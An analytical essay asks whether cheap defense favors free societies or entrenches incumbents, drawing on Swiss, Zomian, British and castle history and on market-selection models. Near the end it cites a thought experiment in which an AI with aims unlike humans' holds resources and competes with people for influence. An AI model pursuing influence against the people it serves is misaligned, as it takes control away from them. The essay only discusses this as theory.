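# Does Cheap Defense Favor Good Values or Entrench Whoever Comes First?

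## What defense dominance means and why its effect on values is disputed

Defense dominance is a condition in which holding territory, resources or a position is far easier than taking it by force. Mountains, oceans, castle walls and trenches have each created something close to it for a time. The idea comes from international relations theory, and the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote an influential analysis of it in 1978. Writers on the long-term future have since asked what would happen if the condition became extreme and stayed that way.

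Defense dominance is appealing partly because people who are too hard to conquer need not organize their lives around the threat of conquest. They can keep a small army, trade with strangers and argue about how to govern themselves. But it gives the same protection to anyone with something to defend, including a dictator who wants only to be left alone or a sect that has closed itself to outsiders. Some writers therefore expect a well-defended world to fill over time with freer and more peaceful societies, while others expect it to preserve whatever societies existed when defense became dominant.

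### What it costs to take and to hold

Suppose a republic with an income of 100 a year borders a conqueror with an income of 300, and the conqueror spends 60 on an invasion force. If stopping each unit of attack takes one unit of defense, the republic must also spend 60. Even if it never loses a battle, it spends most of its income on defense. With fortifications good enough for one unit of defense to stop ten units of attack, the republic needs to spend only 6. If it spends 10 to be safe, the conqueror must spend more than 100, over a third of its income, for an invasion to have much chance of success.

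A defender must spend the attacker's budget divided by that ratio, so the attacker's size still matters. If a conqueror grows tenfold and still spends a fifth of its income on attack, it will spend 600, and the republic will again need 60 for defense. Defense is therefore cheap only if it is cheap against the largest likely attacker, and a ratio that makes everyone safe today may not do so after a century of uneven growth.

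People also say "the defense has the advantage" to mean that, with the forces both sides already have, waiting to be attacked is better than striking first. This matters most in a crisis, when a government that expects to lose by waiting has a reason to attack even if it wants nothing from the other side. The cost ratio acts more slowly, through what a society must give up each year to stay safe. The two advantages usually go together, but the cost ratio affects more directly which societies prosper.

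Defense dominance protects whoever holds something, however they got it. In 1914 the German army overran much of northern France and dug in. The trenches and machine guns that should have favored the French as defenders then protected the Germans, and France and Britain suffered heavy losses trying to push them out. An invader can dig trenches within days of arriving, but a fortress that takes ten years to build would be no help to him. The effect of future defenses therefore depends partly on how quickly they can be built, since quick ones would also protect the gains from a last round of grabbing.

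The same war shows that governments can misjudge whether offense or defense has the advantage. European governments expected short, decisive campaigns because Bismarck's wars had been short and decisive, and each felt pressure to move before the other side did. Defense was already strong, but that did little to calm governments that had not recognized it.

A shift toward defense is not always an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is hard and a modest arsenal is enough to deter it. As offense gains, their welfare falls and then rises again, with its lowest point in the middle of the range. A world that starts out favoring attack and moves only partway toward defense could therefore become worse off. The dispute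 about values concerns the defensive end of the scale, where conquest is hardly ever worthwhile. The model also measures only the welfare of states, which can do very well under an arrangement that their inhabitants would want to leave.

### Surviving and gaining ground

Survival is whether an agent (a person, a firm, a state) continues to exist. Share is the fraction of all resources that it holds. Cheap defense secures survival and leaves share open. Take two societies that start out equal, one growing at 3 percent a year and the other at 1 percent. After a century the faster one holds about 88 percent of what the two own between them, and no soldier has crossed the border. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain and writes about defensive technology, made a related point about competing AI systems in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours: if all of them grow exponentially, the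 ratios of power between them stay as they were, whereas growth faster than exponential lets whoever is slightly ahead pull further away. (The first half holds only if they all grow at the same rate.)

Selection is a process by which some kinds of agent come to hold a larger share of people or resources than others because of their traits. Nobody has to intend it, but the traits must cause the gain. If a kingdom gains share by striking oil, its constitution did not cause the gain, so its rise is no evidence that monarchy outperforms other forms of government. Conquest selects for the ability to win wars, which may or may not accompany traits we would admire. When conquest stops, that selection process stops too, but others may continue.

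An incumbent is whoever already holds territory, resources or power when defense becomes cheap. The term is neutral and covers both elected parliaments and juntas. Entrenchment means that incumbents and their values persist because nothing can displace them. A government that voters could remove but choose to keep is not entrenched. An entrenched government can still decide what happens to everyone inside its borders even if its share of the world economy shrinks over generations to almost nothing.

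Values can outlast the people who hold power. For that reason, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats the persistence of values as much more important than the persistence of any particular ruler or regime. If a dynasty falls to cousins who share all its beliefs, the prospects for good values change very little.

### Peaceful abroad, decent at home

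Benign values, as used here, lead an agent to leave others in peace, produce rather than seize, treat its own members well and stay open to correction. This definition combines two separate facts about a society: how it behaves toward outsiders and how it treats the people inside it. Even "produce rather than seize" covers both, since a ruling group can seize from foreigners or from its own peasants.

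Four imaginary societies help to keep these apart.

The open trading republic elects its government, trades with whoever will trade, admits newcomers and lets its members leave. It wants nobody's land.

The conqueror lives partly by taking what its neighbors have. Land, tribute and captives are a regular part of its income.

In the contented tyranny, a small ruling group takes much of what its subjects make and punishes those who object, but it wants nothing beyond its borders.

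The closed enclave trades little and lets few people in or out. It may have isolated itself out of fear or to protect a creed, and life inside may be gentle or miserable.

| | Treats its own members decently | Treats its own members badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves outsiders in peace** | The open trading republic; a closed enclave whose members live well | The contented tyranny; a closed enclave that holds its members by force |
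| **Attacks outsiders** | A conqueror that shares the plunder among citizens with secure rights | A conqueror that also plunders its own subjects |

The United States fit the lower left cell at the turn of the twentieth century, when it conquered the Philippines while holding regular elections and protecting property at home, at least for most of its white citizens. The republic and the tyranny each have a fixed place in the table, but the conqueror and the enclave don't, because they are defined only by their dealings with outsiders. The table also has no axis for openness to correction, which distinguishes the republic from even a kindly enclave, whose members may be comfortable but wrong about many things, with nobody around to tell them.

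International relations theory sorts states along the table's vertical axis. A "status-quo power" is a state that wants no more than it already holds, and the theory's main optimistic conclusion about defense dominance is that all status-quo powers can be safe at once. Every state in the top row is a status-quo power, so this conclusion applies equally to the tyranny and the republic, which the theory was never meant to distinguish. The dispute about values starts when people apply this conclusion about the top row to the left-hand column.

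A state's conduct is also a poor guide to its values along the vertical axis. When attack is easy, a state that wants only to keep what it has may attack anyway, as the French government did in 1799, hoping that quick victories would break up the coalition threatening its earlier gains. When defense is easy, a conqueror that no longer has the resources to invade successfully stays at home and looks from outside like the contented tyranny, though its values may not have changed. Those values still matter for how it treats the people it already rules, and for what it does if conquest becomes easier again.

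### Whose defense

So far, "defense" has meant defending a border. It can also mean defending a regime against the people it rules, or defending a person against anyone, including the regime. A technology that makes one of these kinds of defense cheaper can make another more expensive.

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished people's fear of their own government from governments' fear of one another. He gave the example of Russia, where police let a protest go ahead, identify the participants using camera footage and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at night days or months later. This is a cheap and effective defense for the regime, but it makes the protesters less safe. He believes Russian forces used the same method in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in March 2022, letting demonstrations happen and then taking people away. Those people lost their personal safety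 because a border had failed. A strong border can therefore protect people from a foreign ruler, but it can also protect their own ruler from foreigners who might have helped them.

Castles raise the same difficulty. A castle that a king cannot take protects the baron who holds it, and whether that prevents tyranny or preserves it on a smaller scale depends on how the baron treats the village. Villagers under a harsh baron may have wished for a king strong enough to take the castle.

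Forethought lists internal rebellion and outside interference as separate sources of disruption for anyone who wants to hold on to power. In the essay's thought experiment, Stalin copies his mind in the 1950s and staffs the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies, which ends the threat of rebellion from within the apparatus. The essay concludes that such a regime could persist indefinitely "absent external interference". A cheap and impregnable border would prevent that interference, but it would not make Soviet citizens any safer from the police.

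The claim that "defense is getting cheaper" is incomplete unless we specify whose defense, and against whom. Encryption and private savings abroad tend to protect individuals, while surveillance protects regimes. A border wall can keep people in as well as out, and the Berlin Wall mostly stopped people from leaving East Germany.

### Three candidate answers

Suppose the four example societies each hold a quarter of the world when defending a border comes to require very few resources. What happens to their shares after that?

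On what might be called the reward view, the republic's quarter grows because of how the republic lives. When societies are safe from invasion, the open and productive ones pull ahead, and the others shrink or come to resemble them. Buterin defends a version of this view, arguing that a world that is easier to defend is better for free and peaceful societies.

The removed-penalty view is more modest. When conquest was profitable, a peaceful society was penalized for being peaceful, because it had to buy weapons it didn't want or be defeated. Defense dominance removes that penalty but adds no bonus. What happens to the republic's quarter then depends on other things, such as growth, migration and competition for unclaimed resources, which may or may not favor it. The concerns that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) raises in his *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* fit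 this view well. He argues that competition rewards power, which is different from goodness. If defense is not dominant, he warns, agents with good values may end up in arms races with rivals who value power for its own sake, and no treaty will end the race because those rivals like building weapons. Defense dominance would remove that problem, but not another handicap he describes, which is that an agent willing to use up everything it has for speed may reach unclaimed resources first.

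According to the freeze view, the quarters stay roughly as they were, or at least keep the same rulers and values. Forethought holds that in a defense-dominant world the first allocation of resources could persist indefinitely. Owners may still trade or give things away, but the final allocation depends heavily on the first.

On all three views, the four societies survive, though the conqueror can no longer live by conquest. The views differ on what share each society ends up with, and on whether values still affect that share once armies no longer link the two. The reward view requires some other selection process that favors good values, while the freeze view requires any such process to be too weak to affect the incumbents. Suppose the republic's share grew from a quarter to a half over a century of peaceful borders. This would support the reward view only if the growth came from the republic's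 openness and not from, for example, a rich coal seam.

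## The argument that cheap defense helps free and peaceful societies

Buterin first made his case in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay about which technologies people should want to speed up. Most of it concerns medicine, computer security and AI, but in one section he argues that a world that favors defense loses fewer lives and less property to conflict, and also helps "healthier, more open and more freedom-respecting forms of governance" to thrive. His historical examples are Switzerland, the Southeast Asian uplands that the political scientist James Scott calls Zomia, and the contrast between island powers and the peoples of the Eurasian steppe.

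He told 80,000 Hours that mindset links safety to good government. People on the Mongolian steppe had to think in terms of "kill or be killed", and he thinks dystopian government grows out of that mindset. People on an island are safe enough to be curious about foreigners and interested in trade.

Mindsets leave few records, but armies and taxes leave plenty, so the argument is easier to test in those terms. Here is a reconstruction:

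1. A society that outsiders can hardly invade needs less militarization: fewer soldiers, lower war taxes, less secrecy.
2. Less militarization leaves more room for open government, because rulers have fewer emergencies to invoke and fewer troops to turn on their own people.
3. Whoever attacks well-defended neighbors wastes what the attack costs, and falls behind those who spent the money on something useful.
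4. So free and peaceful societies thrive where defense is easy.

Buterin's ideal seems to be a place that is both hard to invade and easy to trade with, which is how he sees Switzerland and the island states. A country sealed behind an impassable wall would be safe but would not meet this ideal, because it would be hard to trade with.

A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), he made the stronger claim that easy defense is inherently tied to decentralized or democratic government. The title abbreviates his program of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Where defense is hard and offense has the advantage, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, because constant danger lets someone pose as the protector and entrench himself permanently.

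But the later essay also qualifies this argument. Buterin wants defense of the Swiss and Zomian kind, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were very effective defenses, so he evidently accepts that easy defense can coexist with bad government. The relevant difference between a castle and the Alps must then be something other than how easy they are to defend.

### Switzerland

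In 1315, at Morgarten, men from the central Swiss valleys trapped a Habsburg army on a narrow road between a lake and a hillside and killed much of it. Mounted knights lost much of their advantage in such terrain, and over the next two centuries the cantons, the small states that make up the Swiss federation, became very hard to subdue. Several mountain cantons governed themselves through open-air assemblies where men voted by raising their hands. Buterin points to the modern result, a country with strong cantons, referendums on major decisions, and citizens who often can't name their president. He credits the country's survival to both political skill and the mountains.

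But the cantons also had subjects. When they took Aargau from the Habsburgs in 1415, they sent bailiffs to govern its people rather than admitting them as equals. They took Thurgau in 1460 and most of Italian-speaking Ticino in the early sixteenth century, and Bern took Vaud in 1536. None of these people had a vote in the federation's assembly. Even the cantons' own peasants had limited standing. When peasants in Lucerne, Bern and neighboring cantons rose in 1653 over debts and a devalued currency, the governments crushed the revolt and executed its leaders.

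A French invasion ended Bern's rule over Vaud in 1798. The French plundered Bern's treasury and killed about 400 people in the small canton of Nidwalden, but within five years Vaud, Aargau, Thurgau and Ticino had become cantons with the same standing as the rest. The defenses that had kept foreign armies out for more than two and a half centuries had also protected Bern's rule over the villagers of Vaud.

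Switzerland also fits poorly with the premise that safe societies need less militarization. From the late fifteenth century, its governments hired out regiments to France, the papacy, the Dutch and others, and hundreds of thousands of Swiss served abroad. Swiss regiments fought on both sides at Malplaquet in 1709. A new constitution did not forbid further contracts of this kind until 1848. At home, able-bodied men owed militia service, and in September 1939 the government called up more than 400,000 of them, about a tenth of the population. If arms have anything to do with Swiss freedom, the reason may be that so many people had them, since a government can't easily ignore voters who make up its army. This is a plausible theory of why free institutions last, but it is close to the opposite of the one in the premises, which credits freedom to less militarization.

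The mountains also did not shield most of the Swiss in the Second World War. From 1940 the army planned to withdraw most of its troops into the Alps, which would have left the lowland plateau, where most people lived, to the invader. It hoped to deter Germany by making the Alpine rail tunnels hard to seize. Historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with the gold that Swiss banks bought from Germany, the arms that Swiss firms sold to it and the freight trains that the government let through. The "excellent political strategy" that Buterin describes included these fairly uncomfortable dealings.

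The Swiss case supports a more limited claim, that self-government had centuries to develop in a few valleys because their neighbors found them hard to conquer. It spread to the subject lands after a conquest, and Swiss men gave women the federal vote only in 1971.

### Zomia

Zomia runs from the highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, which Buterin cites, Scott argues that many of Zomia's people descend from families who fled taxes, forced labor and conscription in the rice-growing kingdoms of the valleys. Steep slopes kept armies and tax collectors away, and so did some ways of farming. Households that moved their fields every few years, or grew roots they could leave in the ground until needed, had little for a collector to count or take.

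If Scott is right, his account is good evidence that rough country can keep people free of a state even if they have no standing army. But most hill peoples wrote little down, so historians depend on valley chronicles, colonial reports and oral tradition, which rarely explain why people moved uphill. Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, objected in a 2010 review that much of what Scott reads as a strategy for escaping states could simply be a sensible way to live on poor, steep land.

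Living outside a state also did not guarantee people safety from their neighbors. Scott himself describes hill groups that raided for slaves and sold their captives to the valley kingdoms. In the Liangshan mountains of southern Sichuan, Nuosu aristocrats held slaves until the Communist government ended the practice in the 1950s. Many of these slaves were Chinese farmers seized in raids on the lowlands. The anthropologist Edmund Leach found that Kachin communities in northern Burma moved back and forth between rule by chiefs and rough equality. The terrain stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain which of the two a village had.

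Even on the most favorable reading of Zomia, the hill peoples survived for centuries but remained scattered and mostly poor, while the valley states held the cities and most of the population. Scott does not extend his argument much past 1945, because roads, aircraft and modern communications then brought the hills within the states' reach. A defender of Buterin could say this confirms his point, and it does show that the hill peoples' independence depended on their defenses, but it doesn't suggest that a free upland would have drawn in the lowlands if left alone for longer.

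### Islands and grasslands

The contrast between sea powers and steppe powers comes from Sarah Paine, a historian of strategy, but the idea is older. In 1906 the German historian Otto Hintze argued that a continental state such as Prussia had to keep a large standing army, which its king could also use to intimidate nobles and towns, while England, protected by the sea, could do without one. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, a rule that would have been dangerous for Prussia. England did need a navy, but a navy is of little use for dispersing crowds in inland towns. Of Buterin's cases, this one best supports the premise that safety allows open government.

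Britain's example supports the claim about peaceful societies much less than the claim about free ones. The sea made Britain hard to attack, but it also gave the British a route to other countries. In the eighteenth century the British paid a larger share of their income in tax than the French did, and most of the money went on wars and war debts. British ships carried about three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and a British company conquered Bengal.

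The examples don't match the claim, which is about a world where defense is easy everywhere. Switzerland and Britain were easy to defend when many other places were not, and a country in that position can attack others from a secure base. If defense had been dominant everywhere, Bengal would have been protected too. The British record therefore doesn't refute Buterin's hopes for such a world, but British prosperity isn't good evidence for them either, because some of it came from conquest.

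The phrase "kill or be killed" oversimplifies the steppe. Outsiders found it very hard to conquer because herders could pack up and ride away. According to Herodotus, Darius of Persia chased the Scythians around the grasslands in about 513 BC and went home without conquering them. Chinese dynasties had similar trouble for some two thousand years, until the Qing destroyed the last great steppe power in the 1750s. Herders did lack protection from one another, and that may be enough for Buterin's argument. But steppe rule was not always the dystopia he has in mind. The Mongol khans slaughtered whole cities, but they also tolerated many religions and treated long-distance merchants well, habits he credits to islanders.

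### The castle

A medieval castle let a small garrison hold off a much larger force, often for months. According to the historian Georges Duby, the men who held castles in parts of France around the eleventh century took over the local courts and imposed new dues on everyone within reach, including people who did not rent land from them. Some later historians, notably Dominique Barthélemy, think the change was less sudden and that scribes had begun to describe old practices in new words, but in neither account did castles help the villagers.

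Castles may not have created this kind of lordship. *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024* (2024), a post on a history blog, dates the political change to the ninth and tenth centuries. Until then, Frankish kings had mostly appointed their counts and could dismiss them. Titles then began to pass down within families, first among the counts and later among the men below them. Much of the castle-building came later. If so, castles entrenched local lords who already had a good deal of power, because a king who wanted to remove a disobedient count now had to besiege him.

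In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin writes that the weakness of distant rulers usually leaves people some practical freedom, but concedes that it can also leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress".

Cost explains much of the difference between a castle and an Alp. A mountain protects everyone who lives on it, and nobody had to pay for it. A castle required land, labor and a paid garrison, which was cheap for a lord compared with the cost of a siege but far too expensive for the villagers he ruled.

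Similar stone fortifications had different effects when ordinary people could pool the cost. C4SS's *Zomias Everywhere*, an essay from an anarchist think tank that is clearly sympathetic to such places, draws on the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who saw medieval towns as refuges for runaway serfs. The townspeople built walls against the lords, and in many places villages joined together for the same purpose. Some of these towns later behaved like lords themselves, as when the republic of Florence took Pisa in 1406 and held it as a subject city. Even so, the comparison helps explain what Buterin means by "decentralized and democratic" defense, which is that the people a defense protects should be able to own and run it. Making defense cheap does not by itself give them that control.

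### Which cases get counted

*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, the summary 80,000 Hours published with the interview, says the philosophy has "a strong basis in history". Buterin himself is more careful and speaks of "very plausible historical examples". The examples are plausible, but he seems to have started with societies he admires and then noticed that they were hard to invade. A fairer test would first list the places that were hard to invade, then check how each was governed.

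Such a list would include Afghanistan, where mountains have helped wear down several invading armies without producing much liberal government. It would also include Japan, an island country that a hereditary warrior class ruled from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth while keeping most foreigners out. Iceland would be on it too. C4SS notes that Iceland's early settlers left Norway to escape a king's new taxes and set up a comparatively egalitarian society. The settlers also brought slaves. The ocean kept the Norwegian king out for more than three centuries, but it didn't prevent power from concentrating on the island. A few families gathered up the chieftaincies and fought one another for decades, and in the 1260s the Icelanders accepted the Norwegian king without being invaded.

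The record of places that are easy to invade is also mixed. Flat Denmark, which Germany overran within hours in 1940, is one of the freest countries in the world, though it owes a good deal to larger allies. Poland-Lithuania supports Buterin's argument much better than some of his own examples. Its nobles elected their kings and had wide liberties, while most of the peasants were serfs. In 1791 its parliament adopted a reforming constitution, and the next year Russia invaded to overturn it. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Poland might not have become free even with defensible borders, but without them its neighbors were able to end its attempt at reform.

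A handful of cases on each side can't settle how strong the relationship is, and adding more cases wouldn't solve a second problem. Rough terrain hinders the local government as well as foreign armies, and the freedom of a Swiss valley or a Zomian village may owe as much to weak government control as to protection from invasion. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to illustrate how distance limits despots, and he worries that surveillance and automation will remove that limit. A missile shield would stop invaders without hindering the police at home. A future with excellent defenses could therefore keep out foreign armies as the Alps did but do nothing to limit rulers, in which case the Swiss and Zomian examples would be weak evidence about it.

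### How much attackers waste

Many historical cases support the premise that attackers waste their resources. R. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe collect several in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. German military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and many German cities were rationing butter and meat well before the war. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified Japan by 1590, and two years later he sent his idle army into Korea. Six years of fighting killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and Japan gained no territory.

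But difficulty doesn't always discourage people from attacking. For more than a century before Hideyoshi, Japan's warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large areas, but they kept fighting anyway. In such a stalemate, both attacker and defender waste resources.

Trager and his colleagues go further and show that, once states are at war, more offensive advantage can leave them better off. In their model the attacker's chance of winning is

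m × A / (m × A + D)

where A is the attacker's forces, D is the defender's, and m measures the advantage of offense. If m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's forces for an even chance.

Suppose both sides have equal forces and the attacker adds 10 percent to his. When m is 1, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52.4. When m is 3, it rises from 75 to about 76.7, and when m is 9, from 90 to only 90.8. Extra soldiers are worth most when neither attack nor defense has the edge, so governments at war arm most heavily then. As m rises and offense gains a larger advantage, striking first matters more and the size of the army matters less. Governments then buy fewer arms and keep more of their income for other uses. In a later version of the model, which treats war as a series of operations, strong offense also makes wars shorter because fewer of them stall.

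The result holds only where war is going to happen anyway and offense already has the advantage. When defense has the advantage, a shift toward offense makes a war more expensive. Governments must also care enough about the present to spend some of their resources on things other than arms, since perfectly patient governments would spend everything on arms at any level of offensive advantage. Within those limits the gain can be large. A big enough jump in offensive power can even leave the two states better off in total than they were in a heavily armed peace, because the winner of a decisive war has nobody left to arm against.

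The premise about waste therefore holds for very strong defense but not for every step toward it. The model also doesn't support the idea that attackers fall behind peaceful societies. Its two states are identical, so neither can be the free one. A state that loses drops out with a payoff of zero, and the winner's gains count in full however it treats the people it has acquired. In ancient China the Mohists, a school that opposed aggressive war, helped cities build better walls. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, this reduced the toll of invasion until siege methods caught up. Those siege methods then helped the state of Qin conquer all its rivals in nine years. Trager and his colleagues use that conquest as an example of a decisive war ending a long and bloody rivalry, but the winner was one of the most regimented states of its time.

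### What "thrive" compares

In the 2025 essay, Buterin writes that liberal and democratic structures thrive best when defense is easy. He is comparing a free society in a safe world with the same society in a dangerous one. Poland's fate, England's small army and, with reservations, Switzerland all support his claim. To show that free societies will spread, he would need to compare a free society with an unfree one that is equally safe.

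The earlier example of a republic with an income of 100 shows the gap. The republic feared its neighbor and had to spend 60 on defense, until better fortifications cut that to 6. Suppose a contented tyranny has the same income and the same neighbor, but spends another 10 on policing its subjects. Before the fortifications, the republic has 40 left over and the tyranny has 30. Afterwards they have 94 and 84. Both are much better off, and the republic's lead has shrunk from a third to about 12 percent, because cheap defense removed a burden they shared.

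A real tyranny might gain less than this. If its subjects put up with it mainly because they fear foreigners, it would lose its best excuse once its borders were safe, although rulers have rarely found it hard to invent a threat. Even the conqueror can adapt by disbanding the invasion force and living on what he takes from his own subjects.

The argument gives a good reason to expect that free societies can last where defense is cheap, since they can survive without militarizing or submitting to a protector. But they would gain ground on a tyranny that also doesn't attack others only if people or wealth moved toward them for some reason other than cheap defense.

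## What selection remains when conquest stops

Growth is one thing that could move wealth toward free societies once their borders are safe. A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, separates the effect of growth from that of defense.

A simple model has two kinds of society, producers and conquerors. Producers live by what they make, and their wealth grows at a yearly rate g_p. Conquerors' own economies grow at a yearly rate g_c, and conquerors also raid producers. If producers had no defenses, raiding would raise the ratio of conquerors' wealth to producers' wealth at a yearly rate m. Defense is a number d between 0 (no defenses) and 1 (raids gain nothing), and raiding raises the ratio at a rate m(1 − d).

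The logarithm of the ratio then changes each year by

g_c − g_p + m(1 − d)

Producers gain ground when this is negative, which requires

d > 1 − (g_p − g_c) / m

Suppose producers grow 2 percentage points a year faster than conquerors and m is 5 percent. The threshold for d is then 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, so defenses must prevent more than 60 percent of the losses that open towns would suffer for producers to gain on conquerors. If both kinds grow equally fast, the threshold is 1, and even perfect defense only keeps producers from declining relative to conquerors.

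If the two kinds start with equal wealth, producers hold these shares after a century:

| Defense (d) | Producers grow 2 points faster | Equal growth | Producers grow 1 point slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 27% |

Going from open towns to perfect walls gives every producer 5 points a year, however fast its economy grows. Once the walls are perfect, only growth determines who gains share, so producers who grow more slowly than the former conquerors keep losing share even though they are safe from conquest.

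The model assumes that defense doesn't slow producers' growth. If strong walls cut that growth by a percentage point a year, the 2-point gap falls to 1 point and the threshold rises to 0.8. The model also holds g_c fixed, although a conqueror whose raids keep failing may put his soldiers to work. If that closes the growth gap, producers stop gaining on conquerors at about the time they become safe. Real raiders would also take less once few producers were left to rob, so m would not stay at 5 percent for a century.

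### A republic that starts small

In the next case, d is 1 and the conquerors are replaced with a closed tyranny that wants nobody's land. The tyranny starts with 90 percent of the world's wealth and an open republic has the other 10 percent, but the tyranny grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly.

The republic's share reaches 23 percent after 50 years, 45 percent after 100, half after about 110, and about 86 percent after 200. If growth ends after 50 years, perhaps because there is little left to invent, the share stays at 23 percent. The same growth gap can therefore produce a mostly free or a mostly unfree world, depending on how long it lasts. Halving the gap to 1 point would double the time needed to reach each share.

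Even the 86 percent is less of a victory than it sounds, because the tyranny can still grow. At 1 percent a year, its economy would be about seven times larger after two centuries. If part of that growth is in population, more people could be living under tyranny at the end than at the beginning, even though its share of the total is small.

Cheap defense removes a penalty on peaceful societies, and any reward has to come from growth. I assumed the republic grows faster, but a secure border doesn't make that true. Peaceful growth could favor open societies, or those willing to make people work hard and consume little.

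### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists have studied selection without conquest in markets, where nobody can seize anyone else's property but wealth still moves from some traders to others. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine which of them last.

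A later survey, Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), works through an example with two possible states of the world. These can be pictured as wet and dry years, with 60 percent of years wet. One farmer knows this, and another thinks the figure is 70 percent. Each puts 100 into claims that pay out according to next year's weather, divided in proportion to his beliefs. The accurate farmer puts 60 on wet and 40 on dry, and the mistaken one puts 70 and 30.

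The two farmers share the 200 according to the claims each holds on the weather that comes. After a wet year the accurate farmer has about 92 and the mistaken one 108. After a dry year they have 114 and 86. After ten years, six wet and four dry, the accurate farmer has about 1.25 times as much as the other. His lead grows by about 2.3 percent a year on average, a little more than the growth gap between the republic and the tyranny.

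Patience matters because traders also consume. An economist measures it with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. In this example a farmer with a discount factor of 0.95 eats 5 percent of his wealth each year, and one with a discount factor of 0.98 eats 2 percent. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in what they call a survival index:

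survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error

The belief error is the Kullback-Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is 0 for the accurate farmer and about 0.023 for the mistaken one. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually consumes almost nothing. (He "vanishes", in the economists' phrase, but he need not die. What vanishes is his share.)

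Patience can make up for error. If the accurate farmer has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken farmer has one of 0.98, the accurate farmer's index is −0.051 and the mistaken farmer's is −0.020 − 0.023 = −0.043. Because the mistaken farmer's index is higher, he owns nearly everything in the long run.

The index does not include kindness. Of the traits that make up benign values, only openness to correction is obviously connected to it, because people who accept correction should hold more accurate beliefs. But the market rewards accuracy only about things people trade on, such as harvests and prices. A regime could forecast both very well while believing that some of its subjects hardly count as people. It could also count as patient by holding down its subjects' consumption to build steel mills, whether or not they agreed.

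Open-minded traders can also lose wealth to narrower ones. Suppose two traders will both eventually learn the truth, but one considers more possibilities and so has more unknown quantities to estimate. That trader learns more slowly and loses market share to the other. The loss builds up slowly. With one extra unknown, the narrower trader's relative wealth grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so it rises tenfold between the hundredth observation and the ten-thousandth. But if the truth lies outside the possibilities the narrower trader considers, he loses share much faster than the open-minded trader did, and can be ruined.

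### Where the market result fails

The proof needs complete markets because an accurate trader profits by betting against people who are wrong. Blume and Easley give an example where he can't make those bets. Two traders buy the same asset, which doubles their money, but one of them wrongly believes their money will triple. With the preferences Blume and Easley assume, the optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. The traders start with equal wealth, but by the fifth period the accurate one has about 16 percent of their combined wealth, and by the tenth about 2.5 percent.

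Competition between states is closer to this example than to the complete market. Nobody can bet that a dictatorship's new capital city will stand empty, at least not on a scale that would transfer much of the dictatorship's wealth. A closed tyranny may hardly trade with the republic. Its mistakes still make it poorer, but the wealth it loses does not go to the republic.

The result can also fail in an economy where consumption grows rapidly, as *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) notes. When everyone expects to be richer later, most people have less reason to save. Someone whose appetite for more consumption fades slowly as they get richer will keep saving and gain a larger share of wealth.

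The effect can outweigh the farmer's mistake about the weather. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an appetite fades. Suppose the accurate farmer's is 2, the mistaken farmer's is 0.5, and they are equally patient. With 3 percent growth, the mistaken farmer gains 0.045 on the index, about twice what he loses from his wrong beliefs, so he ends up with nearly everything. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) extends the problem to economies whose total consumption has a ceiling. It finds that when each trader is tiny relative to the whole, one trader's consumption can still grow without limit, and the willingness to save matters again.

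This weakens the hope that peaceful growth will reward good judgment. The small republic needs long-lasting growth, but in a growing economy accurate beliefs can matter less than a desire for more that never fades.

Research on firms has reached a similar conclusion. Blume and Easley's survey describes work by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that try to pay their owners as much as possible over time. Such firms almost surely fail eventually, while some firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. After enough time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not do their best for their owners. The same may be true of societies, if spending resources on what people value leaves less for survival.

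### Copying the winning strategy

So far each agent's traits have been fixed. But a government that sees a rival growing faster can try to do what the rival does, and if copying were easy, no values would have an advantage for long.

The idea has a precedent in mathematics called the strategy-stealing argument. In the board game Hex, players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone of your own never hurts you. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

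In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to contests over the long-term future. He imagines that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with different aims controls the rest. The people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could use the AI's methods for gaining influence. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. The argument requires that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of people with equal resources has one that works about as well for them.

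If this holds for societies, the growth gap is zero, and the republic that starts with 10 percent keeps 10 percent however decent it is. A good society that already owns most of the world would keep its share, but one that was counting on outgrowing its rivals would not be able to.

A tyranny can copy a republic's factories and technical schools. It would find it much harder to copy a press that exposes bad officials, or courts that protect a merchant from the ruler, because a regime with those would no longer be much of a tyranny. The reward view therefore holds only if growth depends heavily on things that a tyrant can't copy and still remain a tyrant.

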